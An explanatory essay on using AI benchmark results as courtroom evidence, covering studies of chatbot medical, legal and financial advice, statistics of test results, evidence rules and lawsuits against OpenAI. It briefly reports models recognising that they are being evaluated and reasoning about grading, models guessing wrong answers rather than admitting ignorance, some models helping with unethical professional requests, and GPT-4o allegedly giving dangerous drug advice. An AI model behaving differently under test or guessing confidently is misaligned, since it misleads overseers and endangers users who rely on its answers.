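Some of the loss occurred because people left out important symptoms, and some because they did not act on correct suggestions. Testers who give the model a complete case history and read its answer directly cannot detect either problem. Tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures either, which matters because developers often use them. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, for instance, describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health. Such tests can catch advice that gets worse over time, but an AI playing a patient may describe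 symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would.

Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the trial to argue that real users would do even worse than their vignettes suggest. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real users could do better or worse, since real conversations also let the assistant ask for missing information. The trial supports the first view, because its participants could converse freely and still did badly. But it tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for context. A trial with current models could show how much that helps. The models' age matters less for Winters, because he used GPT-4o.

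The trial does not show that the chatbots made people worse off than their usual sources, at least on average. This gives some support to a provider that argues its users would otherwise have relied on a search engine, but much less to one that claims its assistant works like a doctor in the home. Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks human clinicians are still better than AI at real-world triage. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he calls performance in real-world triage the litmus test for AI that diagnoses patients.

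### Legal advice from 23 chatbots

Tests of legal advice have focused on whether chatbots give it at all. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from 65 American court decisions about people accused of practising law without a licence. The cases cover immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law.

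One test scenario is based on events in Ohio, where a company charged a couple $995 and drafted a court document for them to file in their foreclosure case. The researchers turned this into a message from a homeowner who has fallen behind on the mortgage and asks which documents to file in court. In two further messages, the homeowner asks the chatbot to write the documents and to suggest legal authorities to cite. An answer counts as information if it explains in general terms how foreclosure works, and as legal advice if it tells this homeowner which document to file.

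The researchers put the 65 conversations, each with three questions, to 23 models released between 2023 and October 2026. They ran each conversation three times with the user's location and three times without it, which produced 26,910 answers. Of these, 58.4 percent contained legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5 percent for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave advice significantly more often. The researchers did not separate refusals from general information in the remaining answers.

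A change in Anthropic's policy may explain some of the increase. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic stopped listing legal advice as a hazard in the constitution it writes for its models. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the policy.

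Chatbots suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81.0 percent of answers but firmly recommended one in only 61.5 percent. OpenAI's newest model in the audit, listed as chat-latest, had the lowest referral rate, at 38.8 percent. Newer models tended to refer people less often, though chance alone would produce a trend that strong about one time in thirteen. The decline within conversations was much clearer, with referral rates falling between the first and second questions for 22 of the 23 models, typically by 12.6 percentage points. Winters's lawyers allege a similar decline in ChatGPT's reminders to see a professional.

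The researchers wrote their questions to draw out the help that courts had forbidden, so 58.4 percent is not the rate in ordinary conversations. They reached most of the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, which may have additional safeguards. They also used another AI model to label the answers. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, its agreement with each of two human reviewers was about 0.6, while the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.78.

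More fundamentally, this test measures whether a chatbot gives legal advice, not whether it does so carefully. A chatbot fails if it correctly tells the Ohio couple which document to file, but passes if it describes foreclosure in general terms, even if the couple miss their deadline because they did not understand the description. As in *Brown v. Shyne*, lacking a licence does not prove a lack of skill.

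The researchers asked four practising lawyers to assess ten conversations each. The lawyers found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice, and their main complaint was that the chatbots did not ask for essential facts. After a car accident, for example, clients tend to talk about broken bones, so a good lawyer asks about symptoms of a brain injury. In the foreclosure cases, several leading models suggested ways to stop a sale, such as bankruptcy, without asking whether the homeowner could afford to keep the house. The immigration lawyer warned that a chatbot's incomplete list of forms could lead the authorities to reject an application.

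That lawyer also objected when a chatbot did ask questions, because the questions covered the user's arrest and deportation history and the chatbot didn't offer a lawyer's confidentiality. Training a model to ask more questions cannot fully satisfy both complaints. The model could ask only for facts that would change its general advice, and refer the user to a lawyer before asking for sensitive ones.

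Forty conversations are too few to give an error rate, and the audit did not have lawyers answer the same questions. The most famous comparison with people in law is the bar exam. Researchers said in 2023 that GPT-4 could pass it, but others dispute their methods. Even if they were right, the exam gives candidates the relevant facts, so it doesn't test whether a chatbot would ask for them, as the four lawyers wanted.

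There is less evidence about people who use chatbots in real legal disputes. Escher and colleagues cite research suggesting that litigants who draft court documents with AI have worse outcomes. But the AI may not be the cause, because people with weak cases may be more likely to represent themselves with a chatbot's help.

### Misconduct, money and guessing

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers all three professions with requests that would break a rule in a professional code of ethics. Hui, Dong and colleagues used AI to write the requests, based on the codes of American doctors and lawyers and of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. They kept only those that three experts unanimously considered violations, which left 2,635 requests: 911 in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine.

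One test gave 19 AI models unethical requests, such as how to leak a client's confidential information to the press without getting caught, or how best to show only the profitable years in a performance report. Two AI models scored each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the safest, while several models built for law or finance did worst. Some of those treated an unethical request as an ordinary client's question and offered a workaround. Providers therefore cannot assume that training a model on professional material makes it behave professionally.

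TRIDENT's requests are written as if from a professional who wants help with misconduct, as Escher and colleagues point out about the legal part. Winters and Bowen Wan were patients asking about their own health. A model could refuse all 2,635 TRIDENT requests and still give Wan a schedule for stopping her epilepsy drug. Hui and colleagues checked that models did not score well simply by refusing everything, but that check does not show whether honest users got good answers.

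Personal finance has the weakest evidence. The established financial tests that Hui and colleagues list, such as FinQA and FinanceBench, mostly ask models to calculate or find facts in company reports. Advising someone on what to do with a pension takes a different skill. *AI Financial Advice*, the 2026 study of survey respondents' prompts, is more relevant because it examines what people ask. Most of the requests for investment advice left out attitude to risk, so an obvious test would be to give an assistant such a request and see whether it asks about risk before recommending a fund. Regulated advisers could answer the same requests, which would provide the comparison with professionals that finance now lacks.

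In all three fields, a careful adviser also has to admit when they do not know something. To measure this in AI models, the testing firm Artificial Analysis asks factual questions and calculates, among those a model fails to answer correctly, how often it gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it did not know. In October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* put the rate at 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

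These rates are shares of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, not of all questions. Suppose one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the other 20. It gives about 12 wrong answers. A second model that answers only 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4 percent of the rest gives 2 wrong answers, but leaves 48 questions unanswered. A student revising for a quiz would probably prefer the first model, but someone asking whether two drugs are safe together might be better off with the second, provided that it told them to ask a pharmacist. The spread among leading models in the same autumn also suggests that frequent guessing is avoidable.

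### Leaked questions and recognisable tests

A high score is less impressive if the model has already seen the questions. Developers train models on text from the internet, where many tests are available with their answers. If a model would normally get 60 percent of 1,000 questions right but has memorised the answers to 200 of them, it will score 68 percent, because it will get those 200 right plus 480 of the other 800. It will still be right only 60 percent of the time when a new patient or client asks a question it hasn't seen.

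During Escher and colleagues' pilot, some chatbots recognised the facts of a court decision and named the case. The researchers then changed names, towns, dates and case numbers, and replaced sums of money with figures between half and twice the originals. These changes make recall harder, although a chatbot might still identify a case from a distinctive set of facts. Recall was less likely in Ramaswamy's test of ChatGPT Health, because the researchers ran it within days of the product's launch and before they published the vignettes. Anyone who repeats the test now will need new vignettes, because the originals are public.

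A model may behave differently when a prompt reveals that it is part of a test, so test results may not show how the model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that its models sometimes reason about how they will be graded, and it lists awareness of evaluation as a limit on its safety tests of GPT-6 Astra. Those tests covered honesty and obedience to restrictions, not medical advice, but the same weakness could affect any test.

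Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the prompts in the ChatGPT Health study were unmistakably an exam. They asked for a letter from A to D and a confidence score, which no patient would do. A model that recognizes a test might answer more carefully because someone seems to be checking, or it might treat an emergency as a puzzle and choose the answer that looks most balanced. To find out which happens, researchers would have to present the same case both in an obvious test format and in messages that look like a real patient's, and have doctors grade the answers to each.

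Measuring real conversations avoids leaked questions and artificial prompts. OpenAI monitors health conversations automatically and says that the share of answers with at least one possible factual error fell by 71 percent in two months of 2026. It did not give the starting rate in that announcement. If one answer in a thousand had been flagged before, a 71 percent drop would still leave 290,000 flagged answers in every billion, and OpenAI reports billions of health messages a week. Most of those errors would probably be harmless. OpenAI would have to follow up with users to learn which ones injured somebody.

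## How a court could use benchmark results as evidence

Courts often admit evidence with known weaknesses and leave the other side to point them out, so a jury can hear about a test that has flaws. Scott Winters's lawyers already rely on one published test, and OpenAI will probably answer with tests of its own. How much a result helps either side depends on what that side wants to prove, because a test that is good evidence of what a company knew can be poor evidence that a particular answer was careless.

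### How courts treat technical standards

Judges have little experience with AI benchmarks, but plenty with technical standards for products such as ladders and forklifts. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) studied 107 American cases that discuss such standards. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near the word "liability", then read the results and selected cases with substantive discussion of how a standard was relevant to the decision.

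They found that meeting a standard is almost never conclusive, and that missing one is rarely enough by itself to make a company liable. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), for example, the judge let the jury consider standards from the international body ISO as one factor, but would not tell the jurors that breaking them proved carelessness. Legislation creates the main exceptions. A Michigan statute at issue in a 2003 case treated the maker of a federally approved drug as having taken due care, with a few exceptions.

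The survey is a useful but imprecise guide. Hurwitz and Lu describe their sample as incomplete and too small for statistical analysis, and reported decisions leave out cases that settled early. They also disclose that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of their analysis from their notes and outlines, and that they then revised the draft. At least one footnote merges two decisions into a single case name, so a lawyer should check the cases before citing them. The general finding is safer to rely on because it matches what *The T.J. Hooper* established about custom.

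Hurwitz and Lu identify several questions that judges keep asking about standards. Five of them apply directly to benchmarks:

- **Purpose:** What does the party want the score to prove?
- **Source:** Who wrote the test? Judges have trusted ISO standards partly because of how ISO develops them. OpenAI wrote HealthBench, so a jury may discount a good score that OpenAI cites in its own defence. OpenAI, on the other hand, can hardly dismiss HealthBench as unreliable when a claimant cites a bad one.
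- **Applicability:** Does the test fit this defendant and this danger? Some judges have rejected workplace safety rules as evidence against manufacturers, because the rules bind employers. A test built from clinicians' questions may be a similarly poor fit for a patient's lawsuit.
- **Timing:** Did the test exist before the injury, and did it cover the version that the claimant used?
- **Expert method:** Can a witness explain how the result bears on the facts of the case?

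Benchmarks also lack the pass mark that most safety standards have. A ladder standard, for example, can specify the load a rung must bear, but HealthBench sets no score at which an assistant is safe enough to release. Someone has to choose that score, and the choice depends on the disputed question of whether to compare the assistant with doctors, laypeople or other AI systems.

### Four things a score might prove

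**That the company knew of a danger.** A result shows knowledge only if the company had it before the injury. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), in which a Mississippi court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. Winters has better evidence than that. When OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, two months before his embolism, it reported a score of 32 percent for GPT-4o. (OpenAI had not yet introduced the adjustment for length, so this figure is not comparable with its 2026 scores.)

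OpenAI therefore knew that GPT-4o missed most of the available points on a health test OpenAI had designed. But an overall score does not identify a particular danger, and some of those points were for minor details. HealthBench groups some of its conversations under emergency referrals, and GPT-4o's results on those conversations would be far more useful to Winters.

**Benchmark results could help show that a safer design was feasible.** Later evidence is more acceptable for this purpose, because it can show what a company could have done earlier. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a case against a maker of lifting platforms, a federal appeal court let the claimants use a later stability standard to support their proposed design.

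Winters may not need later evidence. In May 2025 OpenAI reported a HealthBench score of 60 percent for o3, a newer model that it already offered to paying subscribers. According to Tech Justice Law, Winters bought a subscription that June. OpenAI could reply that o3 was slower and cost more to run, and that a higher overall score does not show that o3 would have told Winters to go to hospital. An expert could test whether o3 would have done so by giving both models his messages.

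**Benchmark results can help show that marketing was false.** A benchmark doesn't set a passing score, but a specific advertising claim gives the court a standard to compare the results against. If a company advertises that its assistant misses fewer warning signs than doctors do, a fair test can show whether that is true. Hurwitz and Lu describe a 2023 case in which a judge allowed expert opinion that a company had promoted its compliance with a technical standard without testing whether it complied.

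Winters's lawyers allege that OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe while knowing that its safety systems routinely failed. "Safe" is vague, so a court would have to decide what it meant before a benchmark score could refute the claim. Even a plainly false claim would not prove that the advice was careless, though it might show that Winters was reasonable to trust the advice if he had seen the claim.

A provider can use good benchmark results as evidence that it took reasonable care by looking for dangers and reducing them. This is a legitimate defence, but it depends on what the test measures. A model can score well on HealthBench even if it fails to advise some users to go to hospital when they should. A claimant can also argue that every company in the industry uses tests that are too easy.

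The defence may be more effective against punitive damages, which Winters also seeks. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally refuse punitive damages against companies that complied with the relevant standards, because compliance suggests that they did not consciously disregard safety. The defence may be less effective against strict liability. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2023 that a manufacturer cannot use compliance with industry standards to show that a design was not defective. California, where Winters sued, lets juries in strict liability cases hear about industry custom for limited purposes, such as judging whether an alternative design was feasible.

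### Expert witnesses and Rule 702

Jurors will seldom see a benchmark score without an expert to explain it. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to screen the expert first. The side calling the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

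A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been leaving these conditions for the jury to weigh instead of deciding them before the expert testified.

Suppose an expert wants to tell a jury that ChatGPT misses half of all emergencies, so its advice to a man with a tender groin was careless. The published test of ChatGPT Health may be reliable for what it measured, but the expert has not connected it to groin pain, to GPT-4o or to months of conversation. A judge could exclude that opinion under the fourth condition. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Kentucky case in which a federal judge excluded an expert who mentioned a safety standard but did not apply it.

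A better expert would send Winters's own messages to GPT-4o hundreds of times, with the same stored memories and settings, and have doctors grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The judge could then see how the method fits the dispute. But the expert would need a working copy of the model, and Winters has asked the court to make OpenAI destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it. If the court orders the model destroyed before other cases reach trial, the claimants in those cases could lose their best evidence. A judge could avoid this by ordering OpenAI to withdraw the model but keep a copy for experts.

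Because Winters sued in California state court, Rule 702 does not govern his case. The state's own rules require judges to exclude speculative expert opinion, so a judge there would probably ask much the same questions.

### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

HealthBench raises another difficulty because an AI model grades the replies, so the scores are partly AI output. If an expert relies on those grades, Rule 702 applies, and the expert should be able to show how often the grader agrees with doctors. The rule does not clearly apply if a party offers AI output without an expert, for instance through a technician who ran the program but does not know how it works.

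A federal committee of judges and lawyers proposed Rule 707 to close that gap. Under the version it published in August 2025, "machine-generated" evidence would have had to meet the conditions of Rule 702 whenever the same opinion from a human witness would. Furman reports that most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that prosecutors and others were already using AI evidence without experts.

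Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always be required. Some argued that unbiased validation tests could establish an AI system's reliability instead, which would give benchmarks a second role in court. The committee's compromise redraft covers only "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and requires an expert except in exceptional circumstances, when it allows other proof.

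The redraft is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided to study it further instead of recommending it, and its parent committee agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

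The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed another solution, which is to treat AI statements as hearsay (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Courts generally do not let witnesses repeat what another person told them as proof that it is true, and Bellin would apply the same limits to what an AI told them.

Neither proposal should keep Winters's transcripts from a jury. He is offering them to prove that ChatGPT told him his groin was healthy and that he believed it, not to prove that the statement was true.

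### The ChatGPT Health test in Winters's complaint

Winters's lawyers cite a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Winters used GPT-4o from June 2024 until his embolism in July 2025. To connect the two, his lawyers allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT Health on GPT-4o's "foundational architecture".

Even if that is true, it does not prove much. Two models can share an architecture and still respond differently to the same symptoms, because their behaviour also depends on training and instructions. The lawyers would need evidence that the fault the researchers found in 2026 already existed in GPT-4o.

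The medical problems do not match well either. The missed emergencies were asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis. The case closest to Winters's, a suspected clot, was among the borderline scenarios, where ChatGPT Health rarely recommended too little care. If his lawyers put this study before a jury, OpenAI will point that out.

The complaint also contains two doubtful readings of test results. The lawyers argue that the more acute the crisis, the less reliably the system sends people to the emergency room. They cite the study's finding about crisis alerts, but that finding concerned patients with suicidal thoughts, not physical emergencies in general. They also say that a newer model failed to reach a 70 percent "success rate" on realistic conversations in August 2025. They are probably referring to GPT-5's score on HealthBench, which is the share of points earned, not the share of conversations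 that succeeded.

The test is relevant mainly to Winters's request that the court suspend OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors have checked them, because it examined the product at issue close to the relevant date. The results will become less relevant as OpenAI updates the product, so a judge deciding the request should ask for a new test of the current version. The test was done too late to show what OpenAI knew in July 2025, does not identify a safer design for GPT-4o, and is weak evidence of how OpenAI marketed GPT-4o.

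For the injury claims, his lawyers could make more use of the British trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, because GPT-4o was one of the three models they tested. OpenAI would reply that the participants who used the models did no worse than the control group.

### Why 960 answers are not 960 cases

In the study, ChatGPT Health failed in 33 of the 64 answers about clear emergencies. The lawyers mention that the study produced 960 responses and then that ChatGPT Health missed over half of the emergencies, so a juror could easily conclude that it failed about 480 times.

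The study is also less precise than it looks from its 960 answers, because they came from 60 vignettes, each presented in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or sex. If the model misjudges an asthma attack in a white man, it will probably misjudge the same attack in a Black woman. The second answer adds some information, but much less than an answer about a different illness would.

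The usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of independent cases. To see the effect of repetition, suppose ChatGPT Health had failed in half of all 960 answers. If every answer counted as a separate case, the margin would be about 3 percentage points. If all 16 answers to each vignette were always the same, only the 60 vignettes would count, and the margin would be about 13 points.

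The truth is usually somewhere in between. Statisticians measure how alike the answers within a group are with a number *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With 16 answers per vignette, the number of independent cases is roughly

*n* = 960 ÷ (1 + 15*r*)

| Likeness of answers to the same vignette | Equivalent independent cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None (*r* = 0) | 960 | 3 points |
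| Strong (*r* = 0.6) | 96 | 10 points |
| Complete (*r* = 1) | 60 | 13 points |

Even 60 may overstate the number of independent cases, because the vignettes are 30 scenarios in two versions each. If only 30 are independent, the margin of error would be 18 percentage points.

The figure that the lawyers emphasise is weaker still, because the 64 emergency answers came from only four vignettes. ChatGPT Health failed in 15, 13, 5 and 0 of the 16 answers to each vignette, which gives an *r* of about 0.6. The 64 answers are therefore worth about six independent ones, and the margin of error is nearly 40 percentage points either way. No formula is very reliable with so few vignettes, but the study clearly cannot establish a general rate of missed emergencies. The margin of error also accounts only for chance, not for the effect of the researchers' choice of illnesses.

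The repeated testing still supports a narrower claim. ChatGPT Health failed on the asthma attack so consistently that the results would be strong evidence for a claimant who had a similar attack in January 2026 and used the product.

### Turner-Scott v. OpenAI and a company's own tests

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and his stepfather sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that on the day he died, GPT-4o warned him that combining sedatives "is how people stop breathing" and, in the same conversation, recommended Xanax for nausea caused by the kratom (PPC Land, 2026).

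Nelson's parents also cite the ChatGPT Health test. The dates and products do not match in their case either. Their medical argument is slightly better than Winters's, because the asthma patients in the test were developing respiratory failure and Nelson probably died because he stopped breathing properly, but an asthma attack is very different from a drug overdose.

The plaintiffs' more promising evidence may come from OpenAI itself. According to Bloomberg Law, the complaint alleges that giving such detailed, personal medical advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics". The quoted passage does not identify the metrics. If they were only a rule against such advice, the breach would be relevant but not decisive, as Hurwitz and Lu found with other companies' internal policies. But if OpenAI had measured how often GPT-4o broke the rule, found that it often did, and left the model unchanged,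 a jury could conclude that the company knew of the danger and accepted it.

One objection is that companies will stop testing if claimants can use the results against them, since a company that never tests has no damaging results to disclose. The parents' lawyers seem to make this problem worse by criticising OpenAI from both directions. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of them accuses the company of releasing its product without "robust safety testing".

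The two criticisms are compatible, since a company can adopt a good measure and then rush the work. The parents allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's planned testing from months to about a week. Ignorance is a poor defence to negligence, because a company is responsible for what it should have known. If a reasonable company would have tested how its assistant talks about mixing drugs, failing to test is a breach. A company that does test can present that work to the jury as evidence of care. OpenAI won the *Walters* defamation case partly because its expert described its efforts to reduce mistakes.

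A company is in the worst legal position if it finds a serious danger and ignores it, and the law should discourage that. But a company that never looked for dangers may face less risk of punitive damages than one that found a danger and responded slowly, because California requires proof that the company consciously disregarded safety. The objection that using benchmark results as evidence discourages testing therefore has some force.

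Companies are more likely to keep testing but choose easier tests. A developer can raise or lower its models' scores by choosing which conversations to include, as HealthBench Hard shows. If jurors treat every low score as an admission of fault, companies have a reason to write tests that their models pass and to publish less. Judges can reduce this risk by requiring claimants to explain what a low score means, and by excluding scores whose risk of misleading jurors substantially outweighs their value as evidence.

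A legislature could go further and keep internal tests out of lawsuits. California already protects most records of hospital peer review committees so that doctors will criticise one another candidly. Similar protection for AI companies would encourage candour, but Nelson's parents would lose what may be their best evidence of what OpenAI knew. A narrower rule seems fairer. A failed test could count against a company only if the company had a reasonable time to respond before the injury and failed to do so. This would encourage companies that are willing to fix dangers to look for them.

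### The gatecrasher paradox

Even a perfect test with thousands of independent cases would not show how good a particular answer was. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In his example, a thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of a ticket, and there are no ticket stubs or witnesses.

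The probability that this spectator did not pay is 50.1 percent. Civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so he should apparently lose. But the organiser could use the same evidence to collect from all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

Most people find that result unacceptable, although they disagree about why. One persuasive explanation is that the evidence has no connection with what this spectator did. The figure would still be 501 in 1,000 if he had bought a ticket and 501 others had not.

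Suppose 100 people with emergencies consulted an assistant and all lost their transcripts. A flawless study shows that the assistant tells 52 percent of such users to stay at home. If that rate were enough to prove each person's claim, the provider would be liable to all 100, including the 48 it had told to go to hospital, but a rate of 48 percent would make it liable to none. Courts have resisted using averages this way to decide individual cases. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus had forced a woman's car off the road at night, and the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses on that street. Massachusetts's highest court held that this was not enough to prove the bus belonged to the company.

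California has sometimes been more flexible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not discover which company had made it. The court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. By analogy, the provider might pay each of the 100 users 52 percent of their losses. But this would be a large extension, because every manufacturer in *Sindell* had sold the same dangerous drug, whereas 48 of these users received good advice.

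Winters and Nelson's parents have the conversations, so they do not need a benchmark average to prove what ChatGPT said. The average becomes useful when the jury considers OpenAI's conduct, because it helps to show whether a bad answer was a rare accident or a common failure that proper testing would have revealed.

The paradox also limits what OpenAI could prove. If OpenAI proved that 99.9 percent of GPT-4o's answers about groin pain were careful, that would be good evidence that it had built and tested the model well, but it would not show that the answer Winters received was careful.
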